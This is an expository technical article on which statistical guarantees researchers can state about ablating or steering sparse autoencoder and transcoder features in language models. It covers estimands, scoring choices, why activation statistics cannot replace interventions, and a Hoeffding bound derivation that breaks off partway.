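# Statistical guarantees on what ablating or steering a dictionary feature does to a language model

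## Dictionary features, interventions on them, and three kinds of guarantee

A dictionary feature is one of a large set of directions that researchers learn from a language model's internal activations, hoping that each direction represents something a person could name, such as legal text or an error in a line of code. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. To find out what a feature does, researchers delete or amplify it while the model runs and see how the output changes. They can test only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, but they nearly always want a conclusion that covers prompts they haven't tested. A statistical guarantee is a statement about the untested prompts that holds with a known probability, given how the researchers sampled the tested ones.

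### What a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder compute

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For every token in the text it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. Within a layer, attention carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the MLP step, give or take some indices, as

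$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the vector after attention. The single coordinates inside an MLP, its neurons, are hard to interpret, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites an activation $x$, for instance the residual stream at one layer, as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes one number per feature,

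$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. This number is the feature's activation, and the feature "fires" on a token when the number is above zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $v_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i .$$

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, by minimizing

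$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|v_i\| \,\right].$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The sum penalizes feature activations, so most of them end up at exactly zero. Without the factor $\|v_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary. Other SAEs use different nonlinearities, such as the JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

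As a toy example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three features, with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no decoder bias. If the encoder maps the activation $x = (2.7, 0.7)$ to $f = (2, 0, 1)$, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = 2v_1 + v_3 = (2.6, 0.8)$, and the error $x - \hat{x}$ is $(0.1, -0.1)$.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's *output*:

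$$\mathrm{TC}(x_{\text{mid}}) = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x_{\text{mid}})\, v_i \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

An SAE describes a model's activations at some point, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a "replacement model". SAE and transcoder features seem about equally interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from each, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The difference between SAEs and transcoders matters little for what follows, since in both cases a feature is a direction $v_i$ with an activation $f_i$.

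### Ablation and steering as edits to the activation

To intervene on a feature, a researcher changes the activation partway through the forward pass (the model's computation on one prompt) and lets the later layers run on from the changed value. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write every such intervention as an edit $\Delta$ added to the activation, $x \mapsto x + \Delta(x)$. The common ones then differ only in how far they move the activation along $v_i$:

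| Intervention | Edit at a token | Edit where $f_i(x) = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-f_i(x)\, v_i$ | none |
| Mean-ablation, with reference value $r$ | $(r - f_i(x))\, v_i$ | $r\, v_i$ |
| Steering, with strength $s$ | $s\, v_i$ | $s\, v_i$ |

In the toy case, zero-ablating feature 1 moves $x$ from $(2.7, 0.7)$ to $(0.7, 0.7)$. Ablation removes only the ablated feature's contribution, so the result still has a component of 0.7 along $v_1$, which comes from the reconstruction error and from feature 3, which partly points the same way.

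These formulas assume that the researcher keeps the SAE's error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, decompose an activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b^{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x),$$

where the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary missed. Suppose someone deletes feature $i$ from the reconstruction and feeds that to the next layer without adding $\varepsilon(x)$ back. The total change is then $-f_i(x)\, v_i - \varepsilon(x)$, and any effect on the output mixes the ablation with the SAE's own inaccuracy. The inaccuracy can easily dominate. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the errors made up 1–15% of the variance, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. With the error term added back, inserting the SAE changes nothing by itself, which is the reason that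 *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives for the practice. The same trick works for a transcoder: leave the real MLP in place and subtract $f_i v_i$ from its output.

However, keeping the error can make an ablation incomplete. If $\varepsilon(x)$ contains some of what the model represents about legal text, ablating a legal-text feature does not remove that part.

If the feature fires at no token of a prompt, zero-ablation adds zero to every activation, so the later layers compute the same values and the output is identical. This holds for every such prompt and requires no sampling. However, it covers only the next token, because the feature may fire on tokens the model generates later, and ablation can then change the output. A feature's label is also a poor guide to whether it fires. *A is for Absorption* describes features that seem to track a concept but fail to fire on seemingly arbitrary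 exceptions. Ablating a legal-text feature can therefore have no effect on a prompt that contains legal text.

Mean-ablation lacks this property unless the researcher restricts it to firing tokens. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 8 when it fires, has an overall mean of 0.08. Mean-ablation sets the activation to 0.08 on the other 99% of tokens, where it was zero. Zero-ablation can also make frequent edits, because some features fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. If such a feature fired evenly across text, more than 99% of 50-token prompts would contain at least one token where it fires, so zero-ablating it would edit almost every prompt.

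Steering edits the model's activations on every prompt. The output may hardly change when $s$ is small, but the algebra doesn't show that the effect is zero for any prompt, so the researcher has to run them all. The researcher also has to choose where to steer and how strongly, and these choices are part of the intervention. Guo and colleagues steer only at the final token, whereas others steer at every token, and each strength is a separate intervention with its own effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune.

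Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the removed one. For larger components, such as attention heads, zero is an arbitrary value. Replacing a component's output with its mean has a clearer meaning. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across a distribution of prompts and keeps what is constant. The choice of replacement can change the result. One test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a selected circuit of components and ablated the rest. The model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros, and in 3% when they came from other inputs. Zero is less arbitrary for a sparse dictionary feature, since the feature is already zero on most tokens, but a bound on the effect of zero-ablation does not carry over to mean-ablation.

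### A hypothetical legal-text feature

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a feature fires on legal text. A researcher draws 1,000 prompts from a reference distribution, such as the questions users send to a general-purpose assistant. The prompts are held out, meaning none were used to choose the feature or the intervention. The feature fires on 50 of them. The researcher runs the model on each prompt with and without zero-ablating the feature, and scores the prompt 1 if the most probable next token changes and 0 otherwise. Thirty prompts score 1.

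All 30 must be prompts on which the feature fires. By the algebra above, the 950 prompts on which it never fires score 0, so the researcher could have skipped the second run on them. Under steering, any of the 1,000 prompts could have scored 1.

A score of 0 or 1 discards a lot of information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by comparison, ablates features one at a time and records the change in the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. But the binary score is enough to ask what the researcher may now claim. The label "legal text" would not have settled that question, because a match between a direction and a concept is only a correlational finding, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses.

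### Average effect, single prompts, every input

The most common claim concerns an average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the quantity as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\left[\, Y(X, I) \,\right],$$

where $X$ is a prompt from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from the distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. When the intervention is the ablation of one chosen feature, $\Pi$ puts all its weight on that one intervention. For a feature steered at several strengths, $\Pi$ would describe how often each strength occurs, and a different mix would make a different claim. In the example the sample average is $30/1000 = 3\%$, and an average-effect guarantee would be an interval around it that contains the true $\theta$ with, say, 95% confidence.

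Someone about to ablate the feature on one particular prompt may want something else, namely a set of plausible scores for *that* prompt. A single-prompt guarantee takes the form

$$\Pr\left(Y_{n+1} \in C\right) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where the researcher builds the set $C$ from $n$ scored prompts and $Y_{n+1}$ is the score of a new one. This leaves room for a fraction $\alpha$ of failures, and it does not say which prompts will be the failures.

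A worst-case bound has the form $Y(x) \leq c$ for every $x$ in a stated set, such as every rewording of a contract clause that replaces words with synonyms. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses formal verification, which computes bounds over a whole set of inputs at once, to prove bounds of this form on a different quantity, the gap between a dictionary's output and the activation it should match. A sample can refute a worst-case bound but seldom prove one. Any one of the 30 prompts whose top token changed refutes the claim that ablation never changes the top token, but 1,000 prompts without a change would not have proved it.

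An example with a score that can take any value from 0 to 1 shows how much these claims differ. Suppose one intervention scores 0.03 on every prompt, and another scores 0.6 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.03, but the largest effect is 0.03 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so only the second can expose a user to an effect far above the average. A bound on the average does constrain single prompts a little. If $\theta \leq 0.03$, then at most 6% of prompts can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.03. But the bound doesn't limit how high those prompts score or identify which prompts they are.

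### The unlucky sample and the bad prompt

These claims involve two probabilities, which people often merge into one "95%". The first is the chance that the intervention has the unwanted effect on a prompt drawn from the reference distribution. It depends on the model, the intervention and that distribution, and collecting more data does not change it. The second is the chance of drawing a sample that makes the intervention look milder or harsher than it is. It depends on how many prompts the researcher tested and how.

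Suppose that ablating the legal-text feature changes the top token on 4% of prompts in the reference distribution, so there is a 4% chance that it does so on the next user's prompt. A researcher who draws 1,000 prompts then has about a 6% chance of seeing 30 or fewer changes, a result at least as reassuring as the one in the example. With a million prompts, the chance of seeing a rate of 3% or lower would be practically zero, but the chance of a change on the next user's prompt would still be 4%.

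In an average-effect guarantee, the confidence level refers only to the sample. When Asiaee states a bound that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky sample, and $\theta$ already accounts for bad prompts. With a 0-or-1 score, $\theta$ is the chance of a bad prompt. The usual single-prompt guarantee combines the chance of an unlucky sample with the chance of a bad prompt, because its $1 - \alpha$ averages over the draw of the tested prompts and the new prompt together. A researcher with an unlucky sample can therefore get a set $C$ that fails on more than a fraction $\alpha$ of future prompts. A worst-case bound involves neither probability, provided the proof is correct and the input belongs to the stated set.

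## Defining the effect to be bounded

A confidence interval is for one particular number, which statisticians call the estimand. A researcher has to choose the estimand before choosing how to compute the interval. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the estimand as the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if one could compute it exactly. They argue that interpretability results are hard to compare because researchers use the same word, such as "mechanism" or "feature", for different estimands.

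For an average effect, the estimand is Asiaee's expected score $\theta$, here with one more source of randomness, $U$:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi,\; U}\left[\, Y(X, I, U) \,\right].$$

$U$ stands for the random draws by which the model picks its tokens, and it drops out if the score doesn't depend on sampled text. The researcher chooses the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the intervention distribution $\Pi$ and the score $Y$, and changing any of them can change $\theta$. For the legal-text feature, the choices are:

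| Choice | In the example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions that users send to a general-purpose assistant |
| Edit | Zero-ablation, keeping the SAE's error |
| Strength | None to choose |
| Token positions | Every prompt token on which the feature fires |
| Outcome | 1 if the most probable next token changes, otherwise 0 |
| Sampling temperature | Irrelevant, since the score uses the most probable token |
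| Side effects | Any change of top token counts, wanted or unwanted |

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of such a claim. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often, this supports a claim about that change under the tested conditions. It does not show that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A statistical guarantee extends the claim from the tested prompts only to the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ they came from.

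### 3% of all prompts, 60% of firing prompts

In the example, ablation changed the top token on 30 of 1,000 prompts, and the feature fired on 50 of them. The average is 3% over all prompts and 60% over firing prompts. Because zero-ablation cannot change the next token where the feature never fires, the two are related by

$$\theta_{\text{all}} = \Pr(\text{feature fires}) \times \theta_{\text{firing}} = 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03 .$$

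The 3% measures how often a user would see a different next token if someone removed this feature from the assistant. The 60% measures how often the model's top prediction depends on the feature where it is active. A second feature that fires on half of all prompts and changes the top token on 6% of those would also average 3%. Removing either feature would disrupt the assistant equally often, but the two would look very different to someone trying to understand the model.

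The SAE also determines which prompts count as "firing prompts". A newly trained SAE may have a feature with nearly the same direction but a different encoder, so that it fires on 80 of the prompts instead of 50, and $\theta_{\text{firing}}$ then refers to a different set of prompts. Neither average is taken over the prompts that contain legal text. If 80 of the 1,000 prompts contain legal text, and 24 of the 30 changes fall on those, the average over them is 30%. Someone who reads "ablating the legal-text feature changes the output 60% of the time" will probably think of prompts with legal text, where the rate is only half that.

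The equation above fails for steering, because steering edits every prompt. Suppose the feature fires on 5% of prompts, and adding its direction changes the top token on 60% of those and 10% of the others. The overall average is $0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 12.5\%$, and about three quarters of the changes happen on prompts where the feature doesn't fire. An average over firing prompts would omit all of those changes, so it is a poor target for someone who plans to steer a deployed model.

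The average effect also depends on what counts as one unit. If a researcher pools the scores from every token position, a 2,000-token prompt gets forty times the weight of a 50-token prompt. That is reasonable for an average over tokens, but not for an average over users' questions. The effect also depends on who asks the questions. Lawyers would make the feature fire more often, so an interval for the general assistant does not apply to them unless the researcher reweights the scores.

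Restricting the prompts can fix the sign of an effect in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated small sets of features in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, on tasks whose answers depend on rules or examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, whereas ablating nine comparable features chosen at random left it at about 94% on average. This contrast is strong evidence that the nine features matter for the task. However, accuracy started at 100% because the team kept only prompts that the intact model answered correctly. Accuracy on those prompts could not rise, so the 82-point fall does not estimate the change over all prompts of the task, which include some where ablation could correct a wrong answer.

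### The edit, its strength and its position

"Ablating a feature" can refer to different edits. Hoang and colleagues kept the SAE's reconstruction error in their accuracy tests. In their main measurements, they instead ran the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it. Both runs omit the error, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the feature. But the later layers start from the reconstruction instead of the real activation, so the measured effect is that of ablating the feature in a model with an SAE spliced into it. An interval for this effect doesn't automatically cover the effect in the unmodified model.

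A bound on the effect of ablating a feature, even a correct bound of zero, does not limit the effect of steering it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives an extreme case from a toy model with known ground truth, which represented some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of a single line. The SAE learned one feature per line, and it fired only for the concept at the positive end, so ablating it had exactly zero effect for the concept at the negative end. Yet steering the same feature in the negative direction moved that concept's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other concepts' outputs on average. This happened for five pairs in two small SAEs, which is too few to estimate how often it happens in general.

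A steering strength needs a unit, and the units differ between papers. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its assistant persona, and steered by

$$x \mapsto x + \alpha\, m_i\, v_i ,$$

where $m_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ anywhere in their data and $\alpha$ is either 2 or −2. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also multiply by a maximum activation, but theirs is the activation of whichever feature is most active on the current prompt. If a feature peaks at 8 across the data and the most active feature on this prompt reaches 30, "strength 2" adds 16 in the first scheme and 60 in the second. The second edit also varies from prompt to prompt. Arad and colleagues' formula, moreover, passes the steered reconstruction to the next layer without adding the SAE's error back, so the edit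 includes the loss of that error.

Defining a separate $\theta$ for each strength is usually clearer than averaging over strengths. An average over 2 and −2, for example, would combine the effects of amplifying a feature and suppressing it, which few people would want. The researcher should also fix the strengths before looking at the scores, or correct for selecting among them.

The choice of token positions changes the edit as much as the choice of strength does. Danilov and colleagues steer at every position. Guo and colleagues steer only at the last token but zero-ablate a feature at every position after the first. In three of the four models they studied, roughly 30–37% of the selected ablations had a noticeable predicted effect, but a statistic computed at the last token put that effect at practically zero. Almost all of those features never fire at the last token. They act earlier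 in the prompt, and the later layers carry the effect forward. Someone who ablated them only at the last token would measure an effect of exactly zero and could honestly report a very tight interval around zero.

### From a changed output to a score between 0 and 1

The token flip in the running example is easy to score and explain, but it does not count changes that leave the top token in place. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. If "Turkish" was already the top token, the flip score for that prompt is 0.

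A researcher who wants to keep such changes can score the absolute change in one token's probability, here 0.054. Another option is the total variation distance between the next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ before and after the edit,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{w} |p(w) - q(w)| ,$$

which adds up the changes over the whole vocabulary. Both always lie between 0 and 1. Interpretability researchers more often use the change in log-probability, which is about 0.14 for "Turkish". It has no upper limit, and it can be large where nothing visible happens: if a token's probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by 6.9, although the model would practically never have produced the token anyway.

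Many standard bounds need a score with known limits. One way to get such a score is to clip the change in log probability, for example with $Y = \min(|\Delta \log p|, 5)/5$. An upper bound of 0.02 on the average of $Y$ then means only that the *clipped* change averages at most 0.1, and a rare change of 12 counts the same as a change of 5. If the study is about those rare large changes, clipping removes the information about their size.

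Often the outcome of interest is a behaviour in a longer text, such as giving legal advice or dropping a persona, and measuring it requires a judge. Danilov and colleagues used a language model. For each feature, they generated 72 steered texts from 12 fixed prompts, in six groups of 12. The judge compared these with 36 unsteered texts, described the most coherent change it could find, and marked the texts that showed it. They kept a feature if at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect in at least two groups. They also checked the judge against human annotations and inspected its output by hand for every feature they kept.

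This works for labelling features, its intended purpose, but would not be adequate evidence for a bound. Each group of 12 texts comes from only four prompts, with three generations per prompt, and nobody drew those prompts at random from a distribution. The judge also chose the behaviour after reading the outputs. To bound how often an effect occurs, a researcher would have to specify the behaviour first and then score outputs from fresh prompts.

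Judges also make mistakes, and these become part of $\theta$. Suppose steering produces legal advice on 5% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of those cases but also 3% of the rest. The expected judged rate is then $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.03 \approx 7.4\%$. With enough prompts, a valid interval for the judged rate will exclude the true rate of 5%. The researcher can either state the claim in terms of the judge's verdicts or estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them.

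Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single score. At temperature 1 it samples, and two runs can differ even without an intervention. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, two independent draws disagree 32% of the time. Comparing one steered sample with one unsteered sample would then show a "32% effect" for an edit that does nothing. Comparing how often a behaviour occurs with and without steering avoids this problem. Danilov and colleagues generated unsteered texts at both of their temperatures, 0 and 1, so they had the baseline for this comparison. Drawing more samples from the same prompts reduces only the noise from sampling text, so a hundred texts from four prompts are still evidence about only four prompts.

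### What else the edit changes

A bound on a feature's intended effect does not limit its unintended effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they knew which concepts each sentence contained. By the usual correlational measures, most SAE features tracked only one of the four concepts. But steering a feature generally affected many concepts, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the SAE's training sentences. The correlational measures didn't predict which interventions would be selective, though the experiments used two small models and artificial sentences, and side effects in larger models may differ.

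Side effects therefore need their own scores. For steering, one natural score measures whether the text still makes sense. Arad and colleagues count how many words from a feature's target list appear in the generated text, but a model that keeps repeating a target word such as "hair" gets a very high count. So they choose the steering strength using the count divided by the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable, and they discard strengths at which the count rises above 3.

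The wanted and unwanted effects are easier to bound as two separate averages, one for the change in the target and one for the change in everything else. Both averages stay between 0 and 1 if the underlying scores do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* instead combines the effects into one ratio, "specificity", which is the change in the target divided by the average change in everything else. This ratio is useful as a description, but it is awkward to bound because it becomes infinite when nothing else changes. It can also be the same for a large effect with moderate side effects and a tiny effect with tiny ones, which the separate averages distinguish.

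### Why activation statistics cannot replace interventions

All of this takes many runs of the model. Activation statistics take much less computation, because one pass over a large body of text shows when every feature in the dictionary fires, and a researcher can then compute which features correlate with which outputs. But a feature can detect something very accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes.

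Arad and colleagues measured both properties. They found the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes by multiplying the direction with the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they steered the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the highest-ranked token from the list rose in probability and rank. In a Gemma-2 model, a layer 8 feature that fired on words like "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Among 100 random features per layer in two models, few scored high on both. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features.

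The distinction has practical value. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, leaving out features with low output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, or 1.9 and 1.2 times the unfiltered scores. The reported two- to threefold improvement on AxBench seems to be relative to the lower SAE scores published with the benchmark. The output score is based on a real intervention, but only on a single prompt at a single strength, so it is better suited to screening features than to supporting a claim about prompts in general.

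Guo and colleagues show that the problem goes deeper than badly chosen statistics. Let $H$ be the model's activation, $F(H)$ the output that the later layers compute from it, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. They consider the effect to first order, meaning the effect one would predict from the slope of $F$ at the unedited activation:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H) \,\right].$$

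They call this the intervention attribution, and they ask whether data on activations and outputs could determine it without any intervention or gradient.

Activations and outputs recorded without steering generally can't determine the effect of steering, as an example with two prompts shows. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the outputs are 1 and 3. The later layers might compute $F(a, b) = a$, $a + 5b$ or $a - 5b$, since all three fit the data. Steering by $(0, 1)$ would then change the output by 0, 5 or −5, respectively. Every statistic of the recorded activations and outputs is the same in all three cases, so none can determine even the sign of the effect.

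The general argument has the same steps:

1. Take all differences between the activations of natural prompts, and call the space they span $V$. Natural prompts only ever move the activation within $V$.
2. Suppose the average edit $\bar{u}$ points partly outside $V$. Then some direction $\zeta$ is perpendicular to $V$ but not to $\bar{u}$.
3. Pick the activation $x_1$ of some natural prompt and add $t\, \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$ to $F(x)$, for any number $t$. This term is zero on every natural prompt, so no correlation, rank test or regression coefficient changes.
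4. The slope of $F$ has changed by $t\zeta$, however, and the attribution has changed by $t\, \bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. By choosing $t$, one can make the attribution any number at all.

The same shift applies to the full effect of the intervention, so the conclusion doesn't depend on using slopes.

The result concerns someone who looks only at activations and outputs. It treats a language model's later layers as an arbitrary function to which someone may add terms, but they are one fixed function, and the researcher has the weights. Guo and colleagues agree, and their remedy is to use the weights, since one backward pass (the computation of slopes used in training) per prompt gives the attribution. The result also weakens as prompts become more varied, because $V$ may then fill the whole space, in which case the argument no longer applies. In their own data, they grouped prompts by task, answer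 and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions. In the median case, nearly all of a steering edit lay outside $V$, partly because the grouping was so fine.

Independently of the theorem, they compared attributions with linear probes, which are regressions that predict the output from a feature's activity. Even in a simple setting, a probe can badly mispredict the effect of steering. Suppose two coordinates always carry the same value and the later layers read only the second. A probe on the first coordinate finds a perfect relationship with slope 1, but steering that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Across four combinations of model and SAE (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1), the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient, so a researcher who trusted the probe would typically have expected an effect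 more than twenty times too large.

Guo and colleagues then carried out the interventions. Among single-feature ablations with a nonzero effect, predictions from slopes had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for predictions from probes. The range for probes is below 50% partly because they count a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that uses only the last token predicts zero for every feature that doesn't fire there. The probes often predicted no effect rather than the opposite effect.

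The attribution is a slope, so it can estimate the effect poorly when the edit is large. At a steering strength equal to the feature's maximum observed activation, the attribution had the same sign as the measured effect for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the two differed by more than half the attribution's size in most cases. Danilov and colleagues use a factor of 2, which lies between these strengths, and Arad and colleagues use a factor of 10 for their output score, with the maximum taken over all features. A correct interval for the attribution therefore applies only to the effect of a small edit. Anyone who plans to steer strongly needs to define $\theta$ at the strength they'll use and measure it there.

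### Effects that differ in direction

Suppose ablating a feature raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. The signed average is zero, and a narrow interval around zero would be valid, even though the average *size* of the change is 0.5. In the running example, the flip rate is 3%, but accuracy stays the same if 15 of the 30 flips replace a right answer with a wrong one and the other 15 do the opposite. Neither average is wrong, but the signed one measures changes in accuracy or bias, while the unsigned one measures disturbance.

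Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to find out how much the effects of a single feature vary. They took three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For a given feature, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it fired at the position of interest, removed it in each, and recorded the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Each context thus yields one long vector. They scaled these vectors to equal length and compared their directions, for instance by the average similarity

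$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} d_i \cdot d_k ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of the effect in context $i$. If the feature always pushes the output the same way, $C$ is close to 1. If $C$ is low, further tests look for other patterns, such as effects that lie on one line but point both ways, or effects confined to a few dimensions.

The study examined two groups of features. The first group helps the model recall which country a city is in. Of these features, 10,632 had at least eight usable contexts, and only 25 of those (about 0.2%) had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. About another 19% had effects with some simple low-dimensional structure. The second group contains 239 features that were active on nearly all prompts of an in-context task, such as copying a word that followed a certain phrase earlier in the prompt. The effects had a consistent direction for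 3 of these features, stayed within a few dimensions for another 3, and were scattered over many dimensions for 74. The remaining 159 fit none of these patterns.

The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and the study covers one layer of one small model. Features that fitted none of the patterns are also not necessarily scattered. But so few features in either group were consistent that only very different cut-offs would make a single direction the norm.

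For copying, the effects scatter because the affected word changes with the prompt. Removing the feature should hurt "apple" when the model has to copy "apple", and "car" when it has to copy "car". Suppose that in 50 prompts with 50 different words, ablation lowers the correct word's logit by 5 each time and changes nothing else. Averaged over the prompts, the logit of any one of these words falls by 0.1, and a researcher who tracks a fixed word would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Measuring the logit of the correct word for each prompt gives an average drop of 5. The outcome therefore has to be defined by what the feature does, which may mean a different target token on every prompt.

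In this study, only 14 of the 10,632 country features and none of the copying features had effects that lie on one line but point both ways, the pattern that can cancel out almost completely. Changes in log-probability or accuracy can still cancel when the full vectors don't, because each measure keeps only one aspect of the vector. The safest course is to record the signed change for every prompt. The researcher can then report the share of prompts on which the score rises and the share on which it falls as two averages, each between 0 and 1.

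### A valid interval around the wrong quantity

A score of zero can have different causes. In the running example, 970 prompts scored 0. On 950 of them the feature never fired, so the ablation edited nothing. On the other 20 it fired and the top token stayed the same, and only these 20 are evidence that the model can do without the feature while it is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* makes it a rule to report every measured effect with the fraction of samples on which the feature fired. In its first round of tests on a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 features had an ablation effect of exactly zero, all because they never fired.

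The same audit also measured a zero effect that came from a sign error in the steering code. The audit matched each known concept in the toy model to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign of the similarity because a direction and its opposite fit equally well. The first version of the steering code then pushed every matched feature in the positive direction. For a feature that pointed the opposite way from its concept, this drove the output below zero. The toy model's final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive.

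If a researcher had run the faulty code on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, every score would have been 0. The 95% interval would have been narrow, close to zero and valid for the average effect of steering *in the wrong direction*. A larger sample would only have narrowed it further. The mistake can't be detected from the scores, because they are correct measurements of the intervention the code performed. The author caught it by testing the code on a small model whose correct answer he already knew, then changed the steering function to require an explicit sign.

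## Bounding the average effect from a fixed sample of prompts

The methods below turn $n$ scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ into an interval for the researcher's chosen average effect $\theta$. They all assume that the held-out prompts are independent of each other and that the researcher fixed $n$ before seeing any scores. Someone who checks the results repeatedly, or tests many features and reports the most striking one, needs wider intervals.

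### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the sample average. The chance that it exceeds $\theta$ by $\varepsilon$ or more has an upper bound, which takes four steps to derive:

1. For any $\lambda > 0$, the event $\bar{Y} - \theta \geq \varepsilon$ is the same as the event $e^{\lambda \sum_i (Y_i - \theta)} \geq e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The chance is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \sum_i (Y_i - \theta)}\big]$.
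2. Since the scores are independent, this expectation is a product of $n$ factors $\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (Y_i - \theta)}\big]$.
3. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The logarithm of the factor starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is the variance of the score under a reweighted distribution. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/4$ under any distribution, so the logarithm is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \lambda^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}$.
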